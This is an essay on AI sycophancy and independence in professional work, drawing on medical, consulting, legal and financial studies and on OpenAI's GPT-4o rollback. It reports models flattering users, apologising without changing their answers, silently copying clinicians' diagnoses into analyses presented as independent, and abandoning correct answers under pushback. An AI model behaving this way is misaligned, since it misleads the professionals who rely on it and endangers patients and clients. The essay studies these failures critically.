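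The second group, 153 primary care physicians, had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong AI answers barely changed their accuracy. Written explanations helped them least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the AI's answer alone. However, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

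Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes. Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which supports this.

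But the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so bad advice could lower it by at most 11.5 points, and swapping one wrong diagnosis for another would not change it. The members of the public started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help physicians with unfamiliar skin conditions, but weaker evidence that they would resist its mistakes in work they normally do well.

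The order of the answers also mattered. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave correct answers only where the AI was also correct. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. This measure also counts physicians who would have missed those diagnoses anyway, and accuracy after both rounds of answers was about the same in either order. Still, the result is consistent with anchoring, because someone who has already written down a diagnosis has something to compare with the AI's answer.

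### Candour and persistence

A professional who suspects a mistake can question a chatbot but not a heatmap. Whether this works as a check depends on how the chatbot responds. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied this with 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

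When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it tended to repeat the recommendation with more statistics and supporting detail. When they pressed further, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If they continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

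Some of these replies looked like concessions. GPT-4 told one user, "You are correct in your assessment", and it apologised for errors while presenting them as minor. The tone was sycophantic, but GPT-4 had not changed its position. A consultant who reads the apology may think GPT-4 has taken the objection into account when it has only reworded its answer.

A candid AI follows the evidence, including evidence that the user supplies. An AI that contradicts its user by defending a wrong answer is not being candid. The hospital's assistant should withdraw its warning about a raised troponin result if the physician says the result belongs to another patient and the record confirms this, but not if the physician only says the warning is annoying.

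| Type of AI | When the user's objection is sound | When the user's objection is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Persistent | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Sycophantic | Changes its answer | Changes its answer |

A firm needs both mistaken and sound objections to test whether an AI is candid. With only mistaken objections, an AI that keeps its answer regardless would also pass, and with only sound ones, a sycophantic AI would. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests models both ways, measuring whether they resist misleading arguments and accept valid corrections.

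The consultants' study is a limited guide to current products. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the investment task has a correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4 could reasonably keep its recommendation when a consultant disagreed, although its empty apologies would still mislead. The logs are also better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how often its arguments changed a consultant's mind.

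Another experiment shows how wrong advice from GPT-4 can harm a consultancy's work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants tasks that GPT-4 could do well and one that it could not. On the tasks it could do well, consultants with GPT-4 produced work that was about 40% higher in quality than that of consultants without it. On the other task, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The tasks seemed about equally difficult to people, so the consultants had little warning of where GPT-4 would fail. Newer models are more capable, but they will fail on different tasks, and users may find those no easier to recognise.

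### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Researchers have often found that professionals ignore AI too much, and also that they trust it too much. Medical Economics reports on an essay that describes algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. The same report cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than whichever of the two performed better alone.

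The two errors can have the same cause. Checking advice properly takes time, so a busy professional goes by how plausible it looks. The professional may reject a good correction because it conflicts with a firm opinion, but a wrong answer can look reasonable if they haven't formed an opinion yet. The same physician could dismiss a correct warning about troponin and sign a faulty summary later that day.

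The doctors in the Barrett's oesophagus study both rejected most of the AI's valid corrections and gave up some correct diagnoses. In a larger workforce, senior staff may reject more good advice, while junior staff may accept more bad advice.

Telling everyone to trust the AI more, or less, mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI contradicts a firm's professionals 100 times, and that the AI is right in 60 cases and the professional in the other 40. As in the earlier example, each error costs $20,000, of which the firm bears 95%, or $19,000.

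| How the professionals respond | Good corrections rejected | Bad advice followed | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a fifth of all contradictions at random | 48 | 8 | $1,064,000 |
| Follow half at random | 30 | 20 | $950,000 |
| Follow four-fifths at random | 12 | 32 | $836,000 |
| Follow 80% of the good and 30% of the bad | 12 | 12 | $456,000 |

If the professionals defer to the AI more often when it contradicts them, but don't get better at judging when it is right, the firm saves a little, because this AI is right slightly more often than they are. The firm saves far more if they get better at telling correct contradictions from mistaken ones. A firm that looks only for ignored warnings, or only for copied mistakes, misses some of its losses, which is why the falling override rate among the lung-clot radiologists was hard to interpret.

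### How much contradiction a firm should want

An AI's contradictions reduce errors overall only if

p × a > (1 − p) × b

The AI is right in a proportion p of the cases where it contradicts the professional, and the professional is right in the rest. The professional follows a correct contradiction with probability a and a mistaken one with probability b.

In the Barrett's study, the doctors followed 86 of the AI's 240 correct contradictions (a = 36%) and 20 of its 70 incorrect ones (b = 29%). At those rates, contradictions reduce errors if more than about 44% of them are correct. In the study 77% were, and the doctors made 66 fewer errors than they had alone.

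Suppose a vendor made the AI disagree twice as often, and only 30% of the 310 extra contradictions were right. If the doctors followed them at the same rates, they would correct about 33 more mistakes but make about 62 new ones, so the net benefit would fall from 66 errors avoided to about 37. With twice as many disagreements to deal with, they might also start to ignore the good corrections, as the primary care clinicians seemed to do when reminders accumulated.

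This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. At the same rates, if missing a disease does nine times as much harm as a needless test, warnings about possible disease would be worthwhile even if only about 8% were right. A hospital may therefore reasonably want an AI that raises many false alarms about heart attacks, if its physicians can check them quickly.

More contradictions from an assistant help the firm only if enough of them are correct, given the harm at stake. The firm also benefits from anything that makes professionals more likely to accept a correct contradiction without making them more likely to accept a mistaken one. An assistant that writes "troponin raised at 14:10, after the normal result you are relying on" gives the physician a fact to check in seconds. One that only expresses confidence that the diagnosis is wrong may persuade the physician just as well when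 it is mistaken.

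## How an AI second opinion comes to repeat the first

A physician who asks the hospital's assistant to check a diagnosis of reflux normally tells it the diagnosis, so the opinion it is supposed to check becomes part of its input.

The first opinion can reach the assistant in three ways. The physician may type it into the question. It may be in the chart, as when the assistant receives an admission note containing "likely reflux" along with the blood tests. Or it may come from a stored profile, a summary of the user's past work and preferences that some assistants automatically add to each new question.

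A language model writes its reply in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text so far, including the firm's standing instructions, the chart, the question, any profile and the beginning of the reply. Nothing in this process forces the model to treat the physician's "likely reflux" as a claim to test and the troponin result as a finding. In the text that models learn from, a note of suspected reflux is usually followed by discussion of reflux, so the physician's phrase makes a reply about reflux more probable. Once the reply starts to discuss reflux, points in favour of that diagnosis become more probable too. Training on users' ratings may strengthen the effect.

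### What an echo costs the firm

Suppose two checkers each get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (10% of 10%). If the second checker copies the first, both are wrong in 10% of cases.

| Second checker | Of 100 errors by the first, how many it catches | How often the two agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
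| Independent | 90 | 82% | 99% |
| Copies at random half the time | 45 | 91% | 94% |
| Always copies | 0 | 100% | 90% |

When an AI checker copies the first answer, its agreement is no evidence that the answer was right, so the firm doesn't get the second opinion it paid for. The checker may still look the most reliable because it agrees most often, and professionals who like agreement may also find it the most pleasant to use.

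An AI can mislead in this way without flattering anyone. The physician has examined the patient, so an AI asked for the most likely diagnosis should treat the physician's opinion as evidence. Suppose the physician puts the odds of reflux at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI finds separate evidence in old records that points 2 to 1 against reflux. An AI that knows the physician's opinion correctly combines the two into odds of 2 to 1 and reports that reflux is 67% likely.

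If the physician takes this for an independent opinion, they multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 2 to 1 and arrive at 8 to 1, or 89%. The AI's report of the old records has made the physician more sure of reflux, when the records should have had the opposite effect. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a related mistake when they counted the same evidence twice. The AI should use the physician's opinion when giving its best estimate of the diagnosis, but leave it out when providing an independent check.

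### Who gives an opinion first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two ways of using a customised GPT-4. They gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the AI the case and could read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with the help of ordinary reference sources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response and decided whether to revise.

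The AI-second physicians scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. The AI-first physicians scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

The researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. Its analyses still seemed to resemble those answers, so the researchers took 29 AI responses from each group, on the same two cases, and compared them with what physicians in the AI-second group had written.

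| What the AI's analysis contained | AI answered first | AI answered second |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The AI-first figures measure how much the answers overlap when the AI has not received the physician's. The AI-second figures are much higher, which suggests that the AI was copying the physician's answers. Telling a model to analyse the case first does not remove those answers from its input.

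The comparison is small, and Everett and colleagues decided on it after the trial. The AI also listed five diagnoses to the physician's three, so it could repeat all three and still add two. It clearly added something, because AI-second physicians improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. But 97% of them said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, about the same as in the AI-first group (96%). Some of that confidence was justified, since their answers had improved, but the rest may have come from seeing the AI repeat their own diagnoses.

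### When the clinician is right and when the clinician is wrong

In a larger experiment, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the first opinion. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Several of the models can be set to reason more or less before answering, which gave 21 versions in all. They ran each version 20 times per case.

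Each version first diagnosed the case alone. It then received the same case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, along with instructions to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician. The share of responses that shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

The expert's input made all 21 model versions more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. But the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve by copying the list. The models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often. That takes more than copying, but even a guess is more likely to be right when it is made from a short list of good candidates.

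The researchers then removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the expert's next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced clinician might make. Given this misleading input, the 21 versions included the correct diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of them. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

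On these averages, telling the AI the clinician's opinion improves the AI's own list if the clinician is right more than about a fifth of the time. That may be a good reason to share the opinion with an AI that is writing a summary or planning tests. But the comparison is misleading for a second opinion, because an AI that repeats a correct diagnosis prevents no error. The hospital needs the check when the clinician has missed the right diagnosis, and in those cases hearing the clinician's list can only make the AI's list worse.

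Most of the newer models remained useful even after misleading input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of its responses when it worked alone and in 67.3% after misleading input. The 48% figure from Everett's trial, which used GPT-4, probably overstates how much a current model would copy. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the physicians' notes from that trial, the share of its responses that had at least three diagnoses in common with the notes rose from 8.3% to 79.4%, so the copying was real. However, GPT-4o was among the worst models in the larger experiment.

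Copying a mistaken next step can harm a patient directly. Over the 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated at least once 78% of the mistaken steps that clinicians rated potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Gemini 3 Pro made barely more of the mistaken suggestions after misleading input than without it, so most of those it repeated were probably its own errors rather than copied from the input.

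Lopez and colleagues distinguish this silent copying from sycophancy, which they think a clinician can usually see. If the assistant writes "you're right, this is reflux", the physician knows it has responded to an opinion. But if it lists reflux first in an analysis labeled independent, the physician has no sign that the idea came from the question.

### Arguing with the AI

The professional's opinion can also influence the AI during a conversation. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose a final diagnosis, then had a simulated clinician argue against it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right. A candid AI would score near 100% in the first column below and near 0% in the second.

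| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Gave up the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o gave in to almost everyone who disagreed with it. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but also much harder to correct. Accepting correction can be valuable even on small points. In Everett's trial, the AI said a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F had a fever, then corrected itself when a physician objected.

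The wording of the objection mattered too, in ways a physician would struggle to predict. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician argued for a wrong one (46%) than when the clinician merely asserted it (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse, giving way to 43% of reasoned arguments and 74% of bare assertions.

### What a stored profile does

An analyst may influence an AI without stating an opinion in the conversation. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), who work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, tested this on financial questions in *The Price of Agreement*. They define sycophancy as an AI's willingness to make mistakes it would not have made without knowledge of the current user, which covers more than flattery.

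The researchers added three kinds of user information. In a rebuttal, the user told the AI that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked it to try again. In a contradiction, the user also proposed a specific wrong answer. The third kind was a profile describing preferences or past work that conflicted with the correct answer. The table shows the accuracy of three of the eight models on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings.

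| Model | No user information | Rebuttal | Contradiction | Conflicting profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |

The conflicting profile lowered these models' scores by far the most. All three scored 83% with a neutral profile, such as one saying that the user likes brief answers, so the conflicting content caused most of the loss. On a second test, in which the AI had to find the documents itself, contradiction lowered the Claude models' scores more than a conflicting profile did. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 65% to 44% after a contradiction but scored 66% with a conflicting profile.

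These profiles were close to a worst case. Another model was given the correct answer and told to write profiles that would lead the AI away from it. One described a senior analyst who could approve or reject AI tools for the whole team and had repeatedly reported AI assistants for calculating that the revenue of Palantir, a software company, had grown by more than 18% a year. A firm whose software stored such a note would give the AI a reason to put the analyst's opinion ahead of the filings.

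Some of the "errors" are also debatable. One question asked how many days Amazon took on average to pay its suppliers, and the profile said that the user's team calculated this with a simplified formula. An assistant that follows the team's formula may be doing what the team wants, as long as it says so. But when the prompt included a conflicting profile, the models acknowledged its influence in only 23% to 49% of their FinanceBench answers. Without that acknowledgment, a manager who received the figure would not know that it was based on one team's formula.

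More ordinary profiles have smaller effects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing an invented user's profile directly before that user's question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. The models therefore seem to respond partly to signs of anyone's character and views, as well as to what they know about the person asking.

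Real conversation histories can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students and tested how models then answered requests for personal advice. Adding a summary of the student increased overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. The students were not doing professional work, and an analyst's history would contain more about companies and less about personal life. It might also contain more opinions on the questions the firm wants checked.

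### Legal work

The closest equivalents in law test what happens after an AI has answered, or how it handles a client's opinion. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* challenged models' answers to 180 questions, mostly about American law. Over 6,305 exchanges, the models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of cases, although the user offered no legal support for the objection. The model that best resisted users who claimed to be attorneys still changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed. A firm could not have predicted this from the accuracy of the models' first answers, which ranged from 60% to 69%. These figures cover only unfounded objections.

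*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on interviews with simulated clients, using 461 Chinese and American court cases. In one interview, the client believed an employer had underpaid a performance bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts, and its memo contained nothing the interview did not support. But it adopted the client's theory without first checking whether the client had a contractual right to the bonus, and resolved none of the legal issues experts had listed. To a lawyer relying on such a memo, the client's opinion would look like the AI's analysis.

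Documents can mislead a legal AI as well. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues altered dates, jurisdictions and other details in legal sources and found that models relied on the altered texts too readily, more so than in comparable medical tests. Most of the models were small, and the errors were in the sources rather than in a lawyer's reasoning. But a lawyer's draft memo enters the AI's input the same way a statute does.

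An AI's answer can also support its user's view against a professional's. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon and later asked her lawyer to reopen it. The lawyer refused because she had signed a release. She gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT's answer was yes, and she fired her lawyers. The input included the lawyer's correct opinion, but her question favoured her own view.

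### Keeping the two opinions apart

The simplest way to prevent an echo is to withhold the professional's opinion until the AI has answered. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the AI first when a model tends to conform. The physician may then anchor on the AI's answer instead, so it is safer for both to answer before either sees the other's opinion. Software could do this by storing the physician's diagnosis and sending the AI only the case. This would take some extra time. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered alone first spent about a minute longer on each case, or a minute and a half excluding those who did not follow the instructions.

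Withholding the first opinion is harder in a hospital than in an experiment. The researchers removed the clinicians' reasoning from the test cases, but a real chart contains a lot of it. Even the list of tests ordered reveals what the physician suspected.

When the AI must see the first opinion, the way the software presents it can reduce the errors it causes. Without reasoning, GPT-5 had scored 10.4 points lower when given misleading input. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning recovered that loss and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps. Zhao and colleagues had a second model remove biased information from user profiles before the first model answered. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on FinanceBench from 24% to 61%, still well below the 83% it reached with no user information.

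Before renewing a licence, a firm can also measure how often the assistant merely repeats the professional's opinion. It could rerun a sample of past cases with that opinion removed and compare the answers. If the assistant agreed with a diagnosis of reflux only when the physician had suggested it, its original agreement was not a second opinion.

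## Which customer the vendor answers to

If a hospital finds that its assistant merely repeats what its physicians say, the hospital can complain, switch vendors or renew anyway. If it renews without complaint, the vendor has little commercial reason to fix the problem. The physicians also influence the vendor, often without meaning to, whenever they rate an answer, use the tool again or switch to another.

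| Route to the vendor | Who controls it | What the vendor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tender or pilot | The firm, often after asking its professionals | Which product won, and sometimes why |
| Contract and renewal | The firm | Whether the tool seemed worth its price |
| Administrator settings | The firm | Which functions and staff the firm allows |
| Ratings of single answers | The professional | Which answers pleased people at the time |
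| Daily use | The professional | How often people come back |
| Switching to another tool | The professional | That use has fallen, but seldom the reason |

### Lawyers as judges in a pilot

The London law firm Charles Russell Speechlys needed a new AI tool in 2025, after another law firm bought its supplier. Legal Futures' *City firm outlines how it chose AI after head-to-head challenge* describes how 46 of the firm's lawyers, from trainees to partners, spent two weeks testing five products on the same tasks, drawn from real but non-confidential work. Their feedback produced 7,000 data points, about 30 per lawyer for each product. Harvey, a legal assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, was the clear winner.

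The lawyers cared more about whether a product seemed to understand legal work than about its speed. Partners wanted accuracy, depth of reasoning and the ability to spot legal issues, while trainees wanted clear explanations and usable first drafts. Partners usually have more to lose from the firm's mistakes, so this fits the idea that people who bear the consequences of errors want candour. But partners also review what trainees draft, which alone could explain the difference.

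This firm probably took more care than most buyers do, but it still based its decision on how competent the answers seemed to readers. One sign of competence it identified was the appropriate use of legal terms, which a sycophantic answer can manage just as well as a candid one.

According to Law360's *CoCounsel Loses Some Early Adopters As Competition Grows*, the American law firm McGuireWoods had used CoCounsel, a legal assistant now owned by Thomson Reuters, since 2023. In a pilot in the summer of 2025, about 150 of the firm's 1,000 lawyers compared it with Harvey and Legora. They "overwhelmingly" favoured the two newcomers, and the firm stopped using CoCounsel at the end of the summer. Its chief innovation officer said the rivals were slightly easier to use and their workflows seemed a bit more advanced.

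The professionals' preferences settled the matter at McGuireWoods, but nothing in that explanation concerns agreement or contradiction. Nor did most firms follow. Thomson Reuters counted two cancellations among CoCounsel's first 23 large law firms. (LexisNexis, which sells a competing product, owns Law360.)

Firms also often buy a tool without giving it to everyone. Law360 cites a September 2025 survey by the International Legal Technology Association in which 36% of law firms used the basic version of CoCounsel, but only about a quarter of those, or about 9% of all firms, had fully deployed it. Fewer firms (25%) used Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product, but nearly half of those, or about 12% of all firms, had fully deployed it. A vendor that wants to grow has to persuade the staff as well as the person who signs the contract.

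### How usage figures carry the professional's taste

At renewal, a firm needs to know whether the tool was worth the money, and usage is the easiest thing to count. The unnamed director interviewed in Asplund's *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey* gets usage reports monthly or even daily and treats the heaviest user as the benchmark. If that lawyer has had 100 conversations with the tool, the director expects the others to have had 50 to 75, and the director's team asks anyone below that range why. Vendors help the firm compare its figures with those of other law firms.

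The director's firm usually signs contracts of a year at most, and prefers six months. It buys few licences and reassigns idle ones to people on a waiting list. These are sensible precautions against waste, but they also mean the vendor can lose a licence within months because a lawyer finds the tool tiresome, without anyone recording whether the tool's corrections were right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm tries two assistants and pays $300,000 a year for 100 licences of each. Both save the firm $5,000 worth of time per user. The candid one also prevents errors that would have cost the firm $9,500 per user, but it annoys people by contradicting them, so only 60 use it, compared with 90 for the agreeable one.

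| | Candid assistant | Agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People using it | 60 | 90 |
| Value of time saved | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Value of errors prevented | $570,000 | $0 |
| Gain after paying for licences | $570,000 | $150,000 |
| Gain if the firm counts only time | $0 | $150,000 |

The candid assistant is worth nearly four times as much, but a manager who sees only usage and time saved would cancel it. It is the better purchase as long as it prevents more than $2,500 of errors per user. To know whether it does, the firm would have to estimate the cost of the errors it avoided.

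The assumption that candour reduces use could be wrong. A lawyer may use the assistant more after it saves them from a bad mistake. Counts of conversations can also be misleading, because someone who gets a straight answer the first time needs fewer conversations than someone who has to ask four times.

The director also learned that lawyers' enthusiasm for a tool is a poor predictor of whether they will use it. About half a dozen junior lawyers said they could not live without one tool, then did not use it after the firm completed the security review and pilot. After the director's team demonstrated it to other groups, the firm nearly quadrupled its licences within a year. Use depends on promotion and training as well as on the tool's output.

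Vendors also quote usage figures. *Legal AI is embedding fast* summarises a study which found that 40 organisations using Harvey used 92% of their licences in an average month. However, an article on Harvey's own website, *2026 SKILLS Survey* (2026), describes adoption as a measure of commitment and "not yet a measure of impact". Adoption now barely distinguishes one large firm from another. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details to a survey said they had used AI made for legal work in 2025.

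The drug company Amgen shows how employees can change what a much larger organisation buys. In 2024 it announced plans to buy Microsoft's Copilot assistant for 20,000 employees. Thirteen months later, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Is Wowing Office Workers, Posing a Problem for Microsoft* (2025) reported that Amgen had expanded its use of ChatGPT after seeing the product improve and hearing from employees that it helped with research and summarising scientific documents. An Amgen senior vice president praised OpenAI for making its product "fun to use".

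Purchasing departments would not normally list fun as a requirement, so the remark suggests that how a tool feels to use can influence a large buyer. But Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot is "pretty important" but customers still prefer ChatGPT* added Amgen's clarification that it uses both Copilot and ChatGPT, and the same executive called Copilot important, especially alongside Microsoft's email and meeting software. Employees had also given a practical reason for wanting ChatGPT, and it may have been the better tool for their work.

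### Tools the firm did not approve

Professionals who dislike the firm's assistant may use another one without asking. In *Partner insight on Copilot vs. ChatGPT*, a post on Microsoft's feedback site, Bilgin reports that employees at many organisations use ChatGPT whatever the policy, which can reduce their use of Copilot. Users apparently found ChatGPT more natural and liked that it remembered their history. The post is one person's impression and gives no counts. Remembering users' history may also make an assistant more agreeable, since stored information about users had that effect on several models in experiments by Jain and colleagues.

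A firm can forbid such use but must then enforce the rule. The innovation director's firm blocks free AI tools on its network and does not let anyone use them with client data. But a network block does not stop lawyers from using the tools on their own phones, and a partner at Butler Snow used ChatGPT despite knowing the firm's limits. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), an overview of surveys by three legal technology companies, finds that lawyers and staff took up AI quickly while many firms were still working on policies and training.

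When employees use unapproved assistants, the firm has less influence over candour, even if nobody leaks any data. A bank's contract could require an assistant that challenges its analysts, but the analysts might still take their favourite ideas to a more agreeable one at home. The bank's usage report would show low use of the approved tool, but it would look the same if analysts had gone elsewhere because the tool was slow or too agreeable to be useful.

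### What users' ratings did to GPT-4o

Ratings can affect a model more directly than usage figures do, because vendors train models on ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined about 15,000 pairs of answers from early assistants, in which people had marked the answer they preferred. A match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, but they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and so did the models that companies train to imitate human choices. The raters were mostly paid crowdworkers and the assistants are long out of date, but the study is useful as an early warning about training on ratings, which vendors continued to do.

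OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the problem publicly visible. According to OpenAI's longer account of the update, the company trains a model by having it write responses, scoring them on several signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether the responses are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

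The weight given to user approval in training can change what a model learns. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.90 for quality and 0.60 for user approval, while an agreeable answer scores 0.60 and 0.85. If approval counts for half of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.725. If approval counts for 60%, the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.72. The change in weight alone is enough to make training push the model towards agreement.

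OpenAI had made several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the model's data, and each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, so the size of each contribution remains uncertain.

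Testing failed to stop the update for a related reason. OpenAI's automated test results looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, whose ratings, choices between paired answers and amount of use suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

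The users in the test were rating the quality that had gone wrong, so their approval could not reveal the fault. A firm that asks its lawyers which assistant they like best risks missing the same fault.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let worrying impressions from testers block a release.

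The episode is mixed evidence about what users want. Individual ratings pushed the model towards agreement, but the reaction to the finished product led OpenAI to withdraw it. Conlon and Schwardmann later found no demand for chatbots more sycophantic than ordinary ones.

### Business products built on consumer models

The ratings that shaped that update came from ChatGPT's users in general, not from law firms or hospitals. Those users' preferences can still affect the products firms buy, because many business products are built on models that vendors also sell to consumers. Harvey uses OpenAI's technology, and Copilot has relied heavily on it.

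The company that sells the business product can filter out changes it does not want. Windows Central reported in 2025 that Microsoft took weeks to examine OpenAI's new features before adding them to its software. Jared Spataro, who led its workplace AI, said not every change to the models was an improvement. The delay could protect a firm from a sudden shift like the one in April, although Microsoft's customers also complained that Copilot was not as good as ChatGPT.

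Vendors also separate the two markets by what they do with conversations. OpenAI says it does not train models on conversations in ChatGPT for Clinicians, its free product for licensed professionals, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. If so, a physician who enjoys being agreed with does not directly train the next model to agree by using that product. But the underlying model may already have learned to agree from the public, and OpenAI can still count how many clinicians return.

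OpenAI responded to the April episode partly by planning to let consumers choose from several personalities, reasoning that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. This works well for tone. In a firm, however, the professional makes that choice, and a hospital that wants strong warnings would have to check that a gentler personality still mentions the troponin.

### OpenEvidence and the direct route to doctors

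OpenEvidence, an American company founded in 2022, built its business by marketing to doctors instead of hospitals. Its product answers clinical questions from the medical literature, with references. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) explains that the core product is free to anyone with the US government's identification number for licensed healthcare providers. Drug and medical-device companies pay for it through advertising.

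Under this arrangement, the doctor chooses and uses the tool, advertisers pay for it, and the hospital may share the cost of an error even though it didn't choose the tool. A vendor funded by advertising needs doctors to keep coming back, so it depends on their satisfaction even more than a vendor with an annual contract does. Advertisers also have an interest in which treatments doctors choose, which is a separate reason to want independent checks of the tool's answers.

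Doctors returned to the platform. In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of 952,008 verified American clinicians who had asked it about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 556,200 of the clinicians were physicians and that monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), 90% of users returned from one month to the next.

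The study had ties to OpenEvidence, which employs three of its authors and licenses articles from *JAMA*'s publisher under a deal reported in Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. But researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work with federal funding, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The main results are counts of questions, which leave less room for interpretation than judgments of quality would.

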